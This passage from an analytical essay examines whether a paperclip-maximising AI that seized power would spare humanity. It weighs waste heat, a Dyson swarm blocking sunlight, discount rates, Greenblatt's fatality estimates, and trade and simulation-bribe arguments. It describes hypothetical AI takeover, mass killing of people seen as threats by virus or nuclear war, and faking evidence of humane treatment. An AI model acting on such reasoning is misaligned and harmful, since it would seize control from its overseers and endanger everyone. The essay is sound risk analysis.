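Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out what this does to a planet like Earth, which loses heat to space at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If industry adds $Q$ watts of heat per square metre, the average temperature rises from $T_0$ by $\Delta T$, where

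$$\frac{\Delta T}{T_0}=\left(1+\frac{Q}{F}\right)^{1/4}-1.$$

Here $F$ is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre, and $T_0$ is 288 kelvin. Industry now adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre. The table gives the formula's results for three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam treat as dangerous.

| Average warming | Likely effect | Industrial heat compared with today | Doublings from today |
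|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | biodiversity collapses worldwide | 500 times | 9 |
| 12°C | large areas become too hot for humans | 1,100 times | 10 |
| 42°C | Earth begins to lose its water | 4,300 times | 12 |

If energy use grew by 2% a year, roughly the average since 1800, the first of these would be about 300 years away. It would be nine years away if energy use doubled every year, and nine months away if it doubled every month. Balbi and Lingam think the formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out other changes to the climate.

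Heat would eventually give the maximiser its own reason to move industry into space, but machines can tolerate more heat than people can. After 14 doublings, the formula gives an average temperature of nearly 130°C, which some electronics could survive.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed Earth anyway. By the same model, covering the whole planet in perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C. But panels take up space, and Binder's would cover all the land on Earth by the time they supplied about 330 times the world's present power. If their output doubled every ten days to a month, that would take three to eight months, and people would have lost their farmland before then.

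These speeds are uncertain. Binder warns that complicated products such as robots and chips might hold growth back more than energy does. Epoch AI complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that almost nobody has worked out how hard it would be for advanced AI to build things like Dyson swarms, and it can name only Binder's energy study as a public attempt at such an analysis. But even if output doubled only every five years, industrial heat would reach the first danger level within half a century.

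### Losing the Sun

The maximiser could avoid most of this damage by moving its industry off Earth early. Armstrong and Sandberg would start by dismantling Mercury to build the swarm. Earth is a less convenient source because taking it apart requires about seven times as much energy per kilogram.

If a maximiser first used Earth's factories to make a thousand times as many solar panels as the plan starts with, it would skip about ten doublings of the swarm and finish nearly seven years sooner. A more impatient maximiser would have more reason to run those factories as hard as it could, whatever that did to the climate.

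The swarm would orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, so its collectors would pass between the Sun and Earth. If the collectors were evenly spread, the share of sunlight they intercepted would equal the share Earth lost. Because their area doubles about every eight months, nearly all the darkening would come at the end. The table uses Balbi and Lingam's energy balance with less sunlight and no industrial heat.

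| Time before the swarm is complete | Sunlight lost | Eventual cooling if the loss stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 years | 1% | 0.7°C |
| 2.2 years | 10% | 7.5°C |
| 8 months | 50% | 46°C |

The oceans would slow this cooling, but spreading ice would deepen it by reflecting more sunlight. People might notice little for the first 30 years of the project and then lose their harvests within a few years. Some of the finished swarm's heat would reach Earth, but as infrared radiation, which crops can't grow on.

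Peters (2025) concludes in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that life on Earth could survive a swarm of solar panels only if the swarm lay beyond Earth's orbit. Even then the panels would warm the planet, so people would need a way to control its temperature. Peters also describes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3°C. It would need about 80% as much material as Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors but supply only an eighth of the power. A maximiser that gave no weight to people would therefore build close to the Sun.

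Once the inner swarm was complete, the maximiser could easily take Earth. The swarm would supply about $1.3\times10^{26}$ watts, enough to boil the oceans away in about half a minute if all of it went into the water. If the maximiser used a tenth of that power to lift material, it could take the whole planet apart in roughly seven months, provided its machinery could keep up.

### Does expansion need all this?

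Sending probes to other galaxies takes much less. Launching Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes would take six hours of a full swarm's output, so a swarm one-thousandth of that size could launch them all in 250 days while blocking only 0.1% of Earth's sunlight. A maximiser that built only what it needed for expansion, away from Earth, could leave people almost undisturbed while it launched its probes.

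This is the best argument that delay protects people, but a maximiser whose probes need so few resources can start turning the nearby planets into paperclips while the probes are in flight. People would get a long reprieve only if something else delayed production, such as a goal based only on the number of paperclips existing at the end, or a decision to wait for better manufacturing methods.

### Three levels of patience

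The table compares three maximisers that differ only in their discount rates. The second column shows how far each expands if it has to finish expanding before it can produce, and the third shows how far it expands if it can produce at home at the same time. The last column shows how much of its total value it would lose by delaying all its plans for 30 years for Earth's sake.

| Discount rate per year | Reach if it must wait | Reach if it produces meanwhile | Loss from a 30-year delay |
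|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | the home solar system | about 210 light-years | 95% |
| 0.1% | about 2,000 light-years | about 28,000 light-years | 3% |
| one in a billion | about 2.5 billion light-years | most galaxies within reach | 0.000004% |

The second column assumes travel at close to the speed of light, and the third assumes fusion probes travelling at 80% of light speed. The most impatient maximiser stays at home if it must wait, because building a swarm at another star takes 36 years after the journey, and by then discounting has removed most of the value.

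If the three maximisers had to finish expanding first, they would start turning nearby matter into their targets at very different times. The 10% maximiser would start in about year 36, as soon as its home swarm was complete, the 0.1% maximiser after about 2,000 years, and the most patient after about 2.7 billion years. If they could produce at home while still expanding, all three would start in about year 36, after completing the home swarm.

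For the most patient maximiser, about five-sixths of the loss in the last column comes from discounting. The rest comes from galaxies that move out of reach during the delay, a loss Ord estimates at one part in 5 billion per year. A patient maximiser therefore loses little by sparing people for a few decades, but its patience gives it no reason to spare them, because it still loses 0.000004% and nothing in its goal makes up for that.

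Sparing Earth also wouldn't have to delay everything else. A maximiser that started on Mercury could leave Earth until last and lose much less than the table shows. It would lose the full amount if it needed Earth's industry to get started and had to wait before using it.

### Greenblatt's estimates

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if AIs acting against their developers' intentions had already seized effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die, on average across the possible outcomes, and the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. These figures come from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Greenblatt describes as low-effort and very speculative. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI changes someone into a very different person without their consent, or copies their mind into a computer against wishes they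 would keep on reflection.

Greenblatt distinguishes three ways people could die. AIs might kill them to win or keep power. Industrial expansion might destroy what people need to live, for example by boiling the oceans or using up the biosphere for material. Or the AIs might want to kill or alter people for its own sake, perhaps because humans featured heavily in their training.

| Cause | People killed | Chance of extinction |
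|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share die | 15% |
| A desire to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover and keeping power | 25% of people on average | 5% |

The last row applies only if industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. The three extinction figures add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

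Greenblatt thinks expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had all the power and no reason to keep people alive. But keeping people alive would probably slow industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. Ord's figure of a fifth of a billionth for a year's delay supports this estimate for a patient AI.

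The month is roughly the time needed to move people into shelters. An AI could run its industry at full speed until it could build them, pause while people moved in, then resume. The people would survive, but the oceans and the biosphere might be destroyed. Protecting Earth as well would mean building more in space, which Greenblatt expects to take less than three extra years and probably less than one. This too should take under a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people only as computer copies might take about a trillionth.

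Keeping people alive would take so few of the AIs' resources that a very slight wish to do so could be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have such a wish, either because they cared a little or because someone else would reward them for it. If they had it, there is about a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AIs have the wish and it keeps people alive. Greenblatt also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger wish, for which the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources. That possibility, and the chance that the AIs don't want to expand quickly, reduce the risk from expansion to the figures in the table.

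In a later comment under the post, Greenblatt was less optimistic, estimating about a 35% chance that rapid industrial expansion kills more than half of people or does something as bad to them, and about a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction.

These averages cover many possible kinds of AI, and a paperclip maximiser is one of the worst. Greenblatt agrees that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged wouldn't keep humans alive for their own sake. The 85% doesn't apply to such a maximiser, and people would survive only if sparing them led to more paperclips.

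Greenblatt argues that an AI's slight wish to keep humans alive might not be enough if the AI is impatient, if AIs compete and can't coordinate, or if an AI makes a mistake or never gets round to such a small priority. Greenblatt's example of impatience is an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million of what it values by waiting a month. The 10% maximiser would lose about 0.8% in a month and the 0.1% maximiser about 80 parts in a million, so both are impatient by this standard. The loss falls to one part in a million at a discount rate of about 0.001% a year. An AI could therefore plan to settle much of the galaxy and still be unwilling to wait a month to spare humans on Earth.

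### Killing people because they are a threat

People could also die before the maximiser needed anything of theirs. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to guard against missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that once it had enough robots to run its industry, releasing a deadly virus would make every later step simpler. Another commenter suggested that it might start a nuclear war, since nuclear weapons are more dangerous to people than to machines.

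Greenblatt replied that human coups usually kill only a small share of the population, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response when the AI could be quietly gaining power. A large nuclear war would probably kill less than a quarter of people. Commenters objected that coup leaders spare people because they want someone to rule and because other countries punish massacres.

The commenters are right that coups are a poor guide to a machine with its own workforce. Greenblatt's point about provoking a response is stronger, but it holds only while people can still respond. A finished swarm would supply about 6 trillion times as much power as humanity uses today. By then the main danger from people would be that they might build another AI, and a maximiser could prevent that by watching them instead of killing them. Its motive to kill people because they are a threat is therefore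 strongest early on, when it still depends on a few factories on Earth.

The more patient a maximiser is, the less it loses by waiting for people to reach shelters, but the more reason it has to remove any danger they pose. A one in a million chance of losing everything reduces any maximiser's expected value by a millionth, but the delay it would accept to avoid that risk depends on its discount rate. It would accept about five minutes at a rate of 10% a year, about nine hours at 0.1%, and about 800 years at one in a billion.

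That needn't mean killing them. A maximiser willing to wait 800 years could disarm people slowly and carefully, which might be safer for it than attacking them. But if it gave their lives no weight, it would kill them if doing so were even slightly less risky. Postponing production adds to the danger to people, because a successful revolt could leave a maximiser that hasn't yet made any paperclips with none at all.

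### Would an impatient maximiser leave people alone?

PhilGoetz's calculation suggested that an agent with a high discount rate would hardly care about the far future. PhilGoetz saw one advantage in this, because a friendly AI, meaning one designed to serve human interests, wouldn't kill 90% of people for being a threat during a "precarious transition period" if it didn't care what came afterwards.

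The remark is right about the direction of the effect, but the AI would have to be extremely impatient for the delay to protect people nearby. A maximiser that discounts at 10% a year would still accept a delay of about five weeks to remove a 1% chance of losing everything. If it could kill the people who posed that risk in less time than that, and without losing much else, it would have a reason to do so. At the rate PhilGoetz used, about 6.9% a year, it would accept a delay of more than seven weeks.

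The remark also doesn't cover a maximiser that wants Earth's matter immediately. With Binder's yearly doubling, a maximiser that discounts future paperclips at more than about 70% a year would have no reason to build more factories first. It would start making paperclips at once from the nearest usable metal, much of which is in buildings, vehicles and machines that people rely on. It would have no plans for other stars to protect, but it would still have a reason to act against anyone who tried to stop it, because they would threaten this year's production.

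Impatience may do more to protect people before a takeover than after one. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI has less to gain from seizing power, especially if much of the value would be gone by the time it succeeded, and is more likely to accept a deal with humans instead.

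## Would it leave Earth alone because Earth is a small share of its resources?

A maximiser that controlled a galaxy would have so many other resources that it might seem to lose very little by sparing Earth. Some people who want AI to advance quickly expect superintelligent machines to leave us alone for this reason. How small Earth's share is depends on what the maximiser needs and how patient it is.

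### How small is the share?

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light and has about 0.2% of the planets' mass. But most of the other planets' mass is hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn, and Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so a maximiser that wanted metal would have more reason to use Earth.

Earth's share is far smaller for a maximiser that can reach other galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that probes travelling at 99% of light speed could reach $2.68\times10^{47}$ kg of planets and other condensed matter, not counting stars. Earth's $5.9\times10^{24}$ kg is about 2 parts in $10^{23}$ of that.

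This figure ignores discounting, which gives distant matter much less weight. Suppose the maximiser expands at close to light speed and uses matter as soon as it arrives. If each cubic light-year holds a mass $\rho$ of planets, the discounted total is

$$\int_0^\infty 4\pi\rho t^2e^{-dt}\,dt=\frac{8\pi\rho}{d^3}.$$

Earth's share of this total grows with the cube of the discount rate $d$, so the share is a thousand times larger for a maximiser that is ten times as impatient. The table applies this to the three maximisers from the comparison of patience levels, assuming that other stars have planets about as massive as the Sun's. The second row accounts for the galaxy being flat, and the third uses Sandberg and colleagues' total and accounts for cosmic expansion.

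| Discount rate per year | Earth's share of the discounted matter | Delay that would lose as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 part in 45,000 | 2 hours |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 11 billion | 3 seconds |
| one in a billion | 3 parts in $10^{20}$ | less than a thousandth of a second |

For a maximiser too impatient to leave home, the share is the full 0.2%.

The last column shows that Earth's matter is a minor part of what a maximiser would lose by sparing people. Each of the three maximisers would lose more if keeping people alive delayed its industry by even a day than it would by giving up the planet.

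### Would it leave a gap for the sunlight?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a machine enclosing the Sun would not have a reason to let Earth's light through just because Earth receives so little of it. Earth's share of the sunlight is the same fraction as \$77 out of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's \$170 billion fortune, and Arnault doesn't have a reason to give someone \$77 just because he can easily afford it.

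If the maximiser leaves Earth its sunlight, it can make slightly fewer paperclips than if it collects all of the Sun's light. A pure maximiser cares only about its target, so it will not accept even a tiny loss without getting something in return.

Yudkowsky adds that the size of the solar system hardly matters. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 billion watts, or roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A machine could keep people alive with far less than a solar system, so whether it does depends on whether it wants to, even if it has a whole galaxy.

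Billionaires do give money away, which somewhat weakens the comparison for a machine with many different goals, as Arnault has, but not for a pure maximiser. Even when billionaires give, the public doesn't get to choose what it receives. A commenter in another discussion of the comparison mentioned that Jeff Bezos had recovered Apollo 11's engines from the seabed and given them to the Smithsonian museums. Yudkowsky similarly argues that random spending would be unlikely to help. If Arnault spent his whole fortune on random things at \$77 each, it would run out after about two billion of them. There are many more things than that to spend \$77 on, so any particular one would probably be left out.

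To keep Earth habitable, the maximiser would have to point the swarm's waste heat away from Earth as well as leave a gap for sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would give off two-thirds of the light they capture as infrared radiation, so Earth would otherwise get its normal sunlight through the gap and almost as much heat again from the swarm. By Balbi and Lingam's energy balance, this would warm the planet by about 50°C, enough for it to start losing its water.

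In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares considers the hope that a machine might mine asteroids and ignore us. The machine can use both the Sun and the biosphere, and it gains from burning the biosphere as long as this releases more energy than collecting the fuel takes. From memory, Soares puts the energy in a square metre of living things at about ten times what a day's sunlight delivers to the same area.

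That energy would be useful only early on. Even if every square metre of Earth held that much, a finished swarm would supply the total in about a thousandth of a second. Soares also makes a more general point, which holds even if the biosphere isn't valuable. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares our position with that of chimpanzees. Few people want to harm chimpanzees, but people want land and timber, and they can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up any land they already have.

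Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Like Greenblatt, he concluded that even a very weak reason to keep people alive could outweigh the value of their matter.

### Could people pay for their sunlight?

Trade would give a pure maximiser a reason to leave Earth alone. The usual argument for this is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which shows that a country can gain by trading with one that is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, one needs 26 hours of work to make them and the other needs 50. If the first makes all 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and the second makes the other 45 hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

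The example assumes that both countries continue to exist. Horses could still pull loads after people had cars, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate, and many were slaughtered. Similarly, the maximiser would gain from leaving people their sunlight only if they used it to make something worth more to the maximiser than what it could make with the same light.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic. Thompson models an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc that humans own, perhaps to make paperclips. If a government can punish theft, and punishing it does people less harm than putting up with it, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but people can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes only part of their zinc so that they stay. Neither case applies to a maximiser that already controls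 everything around it.

In Thompson's third case, the AI has no effective rivals and people can't leave. It can take everything they have, after which they have little reason to produce more, or it can tax them every year. Let $S$ be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, $s$ what it can take in each later year, and $T$ the yearly tax. With a yearly discount factor of $\delta$, taxing is at least as good when

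$$\delta\ge\frac{S-T}{S-s}.$$

For example, suppose the AI could take 100 tonnes of zinc now and 2 tonnes in each later year, or collect 10 tonnes in tax every year. It would choose the tax if its discount rate were below about 8.5% a year. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and concludes that a dominant AI would rule people as a "rational autocrat" instead of destroying them. A long life doesn't guarantee patience, though, because the AI's goal might favour earlier paperclips.

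The larger problem is that the model leaves out a third choice, removing the people and putting machines on their land. In a footnote, Thompson argues that human labour would still be useful, because the AI could spend its own computing power on harder problems, such as designing nanomachines. But the AI could build simple machines to do the mining for it, and Soares suggests that it might replace people with drones, which it wouldn't have to pay.

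Suppose machines on the same land would yield 11 tonnes of zinc a year from the second year on. Removing the people and building the machines uses up resources worth 150 tonnes, but the AI gets the 100 tonnes that people already have. The table shows the discounted value of each choice in tonnes.

| Discount rate per year | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 119 | 105 | 55 |
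| 5% | 139 | 205 | 165 |
| 0.1% | 2,099 | 10,005 | 10,945 |

In Thompson's model, patience protects people. The most impatient AI robs them, but a more patient one taxes them because robbing them would reduce what they produce later. Once machines can make better use of the land, patience has the opposite effect. The most patient AI replaces people because even small yearly gains eventually add up to more than the resources used to replace them.

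Machines could probably make better use of Earth's land and sunlight than people do. With Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors, the sunlight that falls on Earth would supply nearly 3,000 times as much power as humanity uses now. Thompson's result therefore holds only until the AI can build such machines. A maximiser that could cover the Sun with collectors could almost certainly build them.

Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. If people produce just enough to live on, there is little to steal, so the AI has to pay them in advance to produce more. An AI too impatient to do this ignores them. But an AI that ignores people also leaves them their land and sunlight, and the model doesn't include that as a loss to the AI.

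Finally, Thompson suggests that people might bribe a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage it does to them. The bribe would have to be something the AI couldn't make more efficiently itself. *Resources for Chapter 5*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. This applies especially to a problem as simple as making paperclips.

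### Could sparing people earn a reward from someone else?

A pure maximiser might keep people alive if it expected somebody else to reward it for doing so. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, addresses such a machine and argues that exterminating humanity isn't in its interest. One version of the argument is that the machine might one day meet an alien civilisation that judges it by how it treated its creators. If it had spared them when it could easily have killed them, the aliens might be more willing to trade with it or share territory.

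Even a very small chance that sparing people would lead to a better deal with aliens could be enough reason for a maximiser to spare them. If sparing them delayed all its launches by a month, a maximiser that didn't discount the future would lose about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies within reach, by Ord's estimate. If there were a one in a million chance that the better deal would gain it an extra 0.01% of those galaxies, the expected gain would be one part in 10 billion, six times the loss.

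But there is an equally small chance that sparing people would backfire. People might help the aliens or build a rival AI, and some aliens might prefer to deal with a ruthless neighbour. The maximiser would have to weigh these risks against the possible benefits, and it isn't obvious which would be greater. Aliens would also find it hard to check from a distance whether people were living well, so the maximiser might fake the evidence.

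Records of people might serve nearly as well as living people. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save brain scans and sell them to aliens. Killing people is irreversible, so a maximiser unsure of what aliens want has some reason to preserve its options, but scans and DNA samples would preserve many of them without leaving Earth habitable. The argument also assumes the maximiser is patient. One that discounts the future at 10% a year would give almost no weight to meeting aliens even 300 years from now.

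*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a reward that wouldn't depend on aliens. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it could run many simulations of societies about to create powerful AI. If an AI took over in one of these simulations and left the people alone, the simulators would give it ten real planets, while an AI that harmed people could expect at most a computer to run on.

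An AI that took over in the real world couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations. To earn the reward, it would have to rewrite itself so that it would never harm people, and do this before it became clever enough to find out whether its world was real. It could then expand through the rest of the universe, but it would leave Earth alone even if it later decided that its world was real.

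Matolcsi argues that this should persuade even a paperclip maximiser. If $p$ is the chance that it is in such a simulation, sparing Earth gains it ten planets with probability $p$ and loses it one with probability $1-p$. This is worthwhile if

$$10p>1-p,$$

or if $p$ is above 1/11.

The calculation includes the planet but leaves out any delay from sparing it. For a maximiser that doesn't discount, delaying all launches by a month would lose it as much condensed matter as about 800 billion Earths. Matolcsi's offer of ten planets would therefore work only if the maximiser could spare Earth with almost no delay. The simulators could offer more, since even a trillion Earths' worth of matter would be only about one part in 45 billion of what they might control, although they would have to give that much to every AI that behaved well.

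Soares doubts that humans who succeed elsewhere could offer enough to make up for humanity's failures here. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares supposes that our survival would take 75 lucky coincidences in a row, each with even odds, which gives a chance of about 3 in $10^{23}$. Soares estimates that at those odds the survivors could hardly buy back a single star, even if they offered everything they had. By Sandberg and colleagues' figures, all the survivors' planets and other condensed matter, discounted by those odds, would be worth about as much as one Earth.

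Matolcsi replies that our chances aren't nearly that bad, and that we could reasonably estimate the odds as of 200 years ago instead of today. This seems right, since few people who study the question would put the chance of success anywhere near that low. But the maximiser would make its own estimate from better evidence than ours. It would also need to believe that the survivors would choose to run these simulations.

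### What if it cared about people a little?

An agent with several goals could spare people without expecting anything in return. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about \$100 a year, and people spend much more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano thinks most minds probably have similarly untidy preferences, and knows of no convincing reason to expect an AI to care nothing about people.

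Whether an agent that cares about humans would spare Earth depends as much on the form of that concern as on its strength. Suppose an agent wants mostly paperclips but also values human lives, and gains the same amount from every extra life. If a tonne of matter gives it more value as paperclips than as support for people, it will turn every tonne into paperclips, so a weak concern of this kind wouldn't save anyone. If the agent instead cares mainly that humanity survives at all, it gains a lot from sparing the first planet and little from adding a second. It would spare Earth as long as it valued humanity's survival more than the paperclips it would give up.

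*Can the AI be satisfied* observes that people want only a limited amount of oxygen, but their wants as a whole have no limit because they would keep improving the world for as long as it was easy. Similarly, an AI with a thousand modest goals and one unlimited goal would find a use for every galaxy it could reach. Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would begin on Earth and might ruin it before moving on.

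*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same online material, argues that slight concern probably wouldn't give people what they want. An AI that liked humans might alter them to suit its other tastes, much as people might remove painful parasites from nature. One that wanted to satisfy "people" might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous. One that granted wishes might destroy humanity if somebody wished for it. Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly in the right way is almost as hard as giving it human values in full.

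These examples are better evidence against a good future than against survival. In several of them people stay alive, even if an AI runs their world by the moral standards of the 2020s forever. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* accepts that survival is possible but says that everyone dying is overwhelmingly more likely. Most kinds of concern going wrong isn't enough to support that conclusion, because many of them would still give an AI a reason not to kill everyone.

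Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that humanity is likely to survive but lose almost all of the reachable universe to AIs. People would live well on a small share of it, with no prospect of getting more. For this to happen, AIs would need to care about humans only slightly, about as much as we would probably care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that we could easily save from dying out. Nesov thinks training on human writing might make AIs care that much.

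A share that is small for the AIs could still be enormous for us. A billionth of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach would be four galaxies, and even a trillionth would contain hundreds of millions of stars. Nesov also doubts that AIs would treat people as we treat farm animals. Farm animals suffer because people want their meat, milk and eggs, whereas advanced AIs would need nothing from people.

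None of this applies to a pure maximiser. It wouldn't need anything from people either, except their matter, and it wouldn't have the slight concern that Nesov's argument depends on. *Losing the Future*, also from the book's online material, argues more generally that something will probably last into the distant future only if somebody there wants it to.

Like Greenblatt, a commenter on Nesov's essay thought that an AI's impatience could outweigh a slight concern for people, so it might convert the biosphere into computers straight away. Nesov replied that it could scan everyone first and rebuild them later. An AI that wanted to use fewer resources could skip the scans and restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Nesov accepts that skipping the scans would kill everyone now alive, although humanity would have a future.
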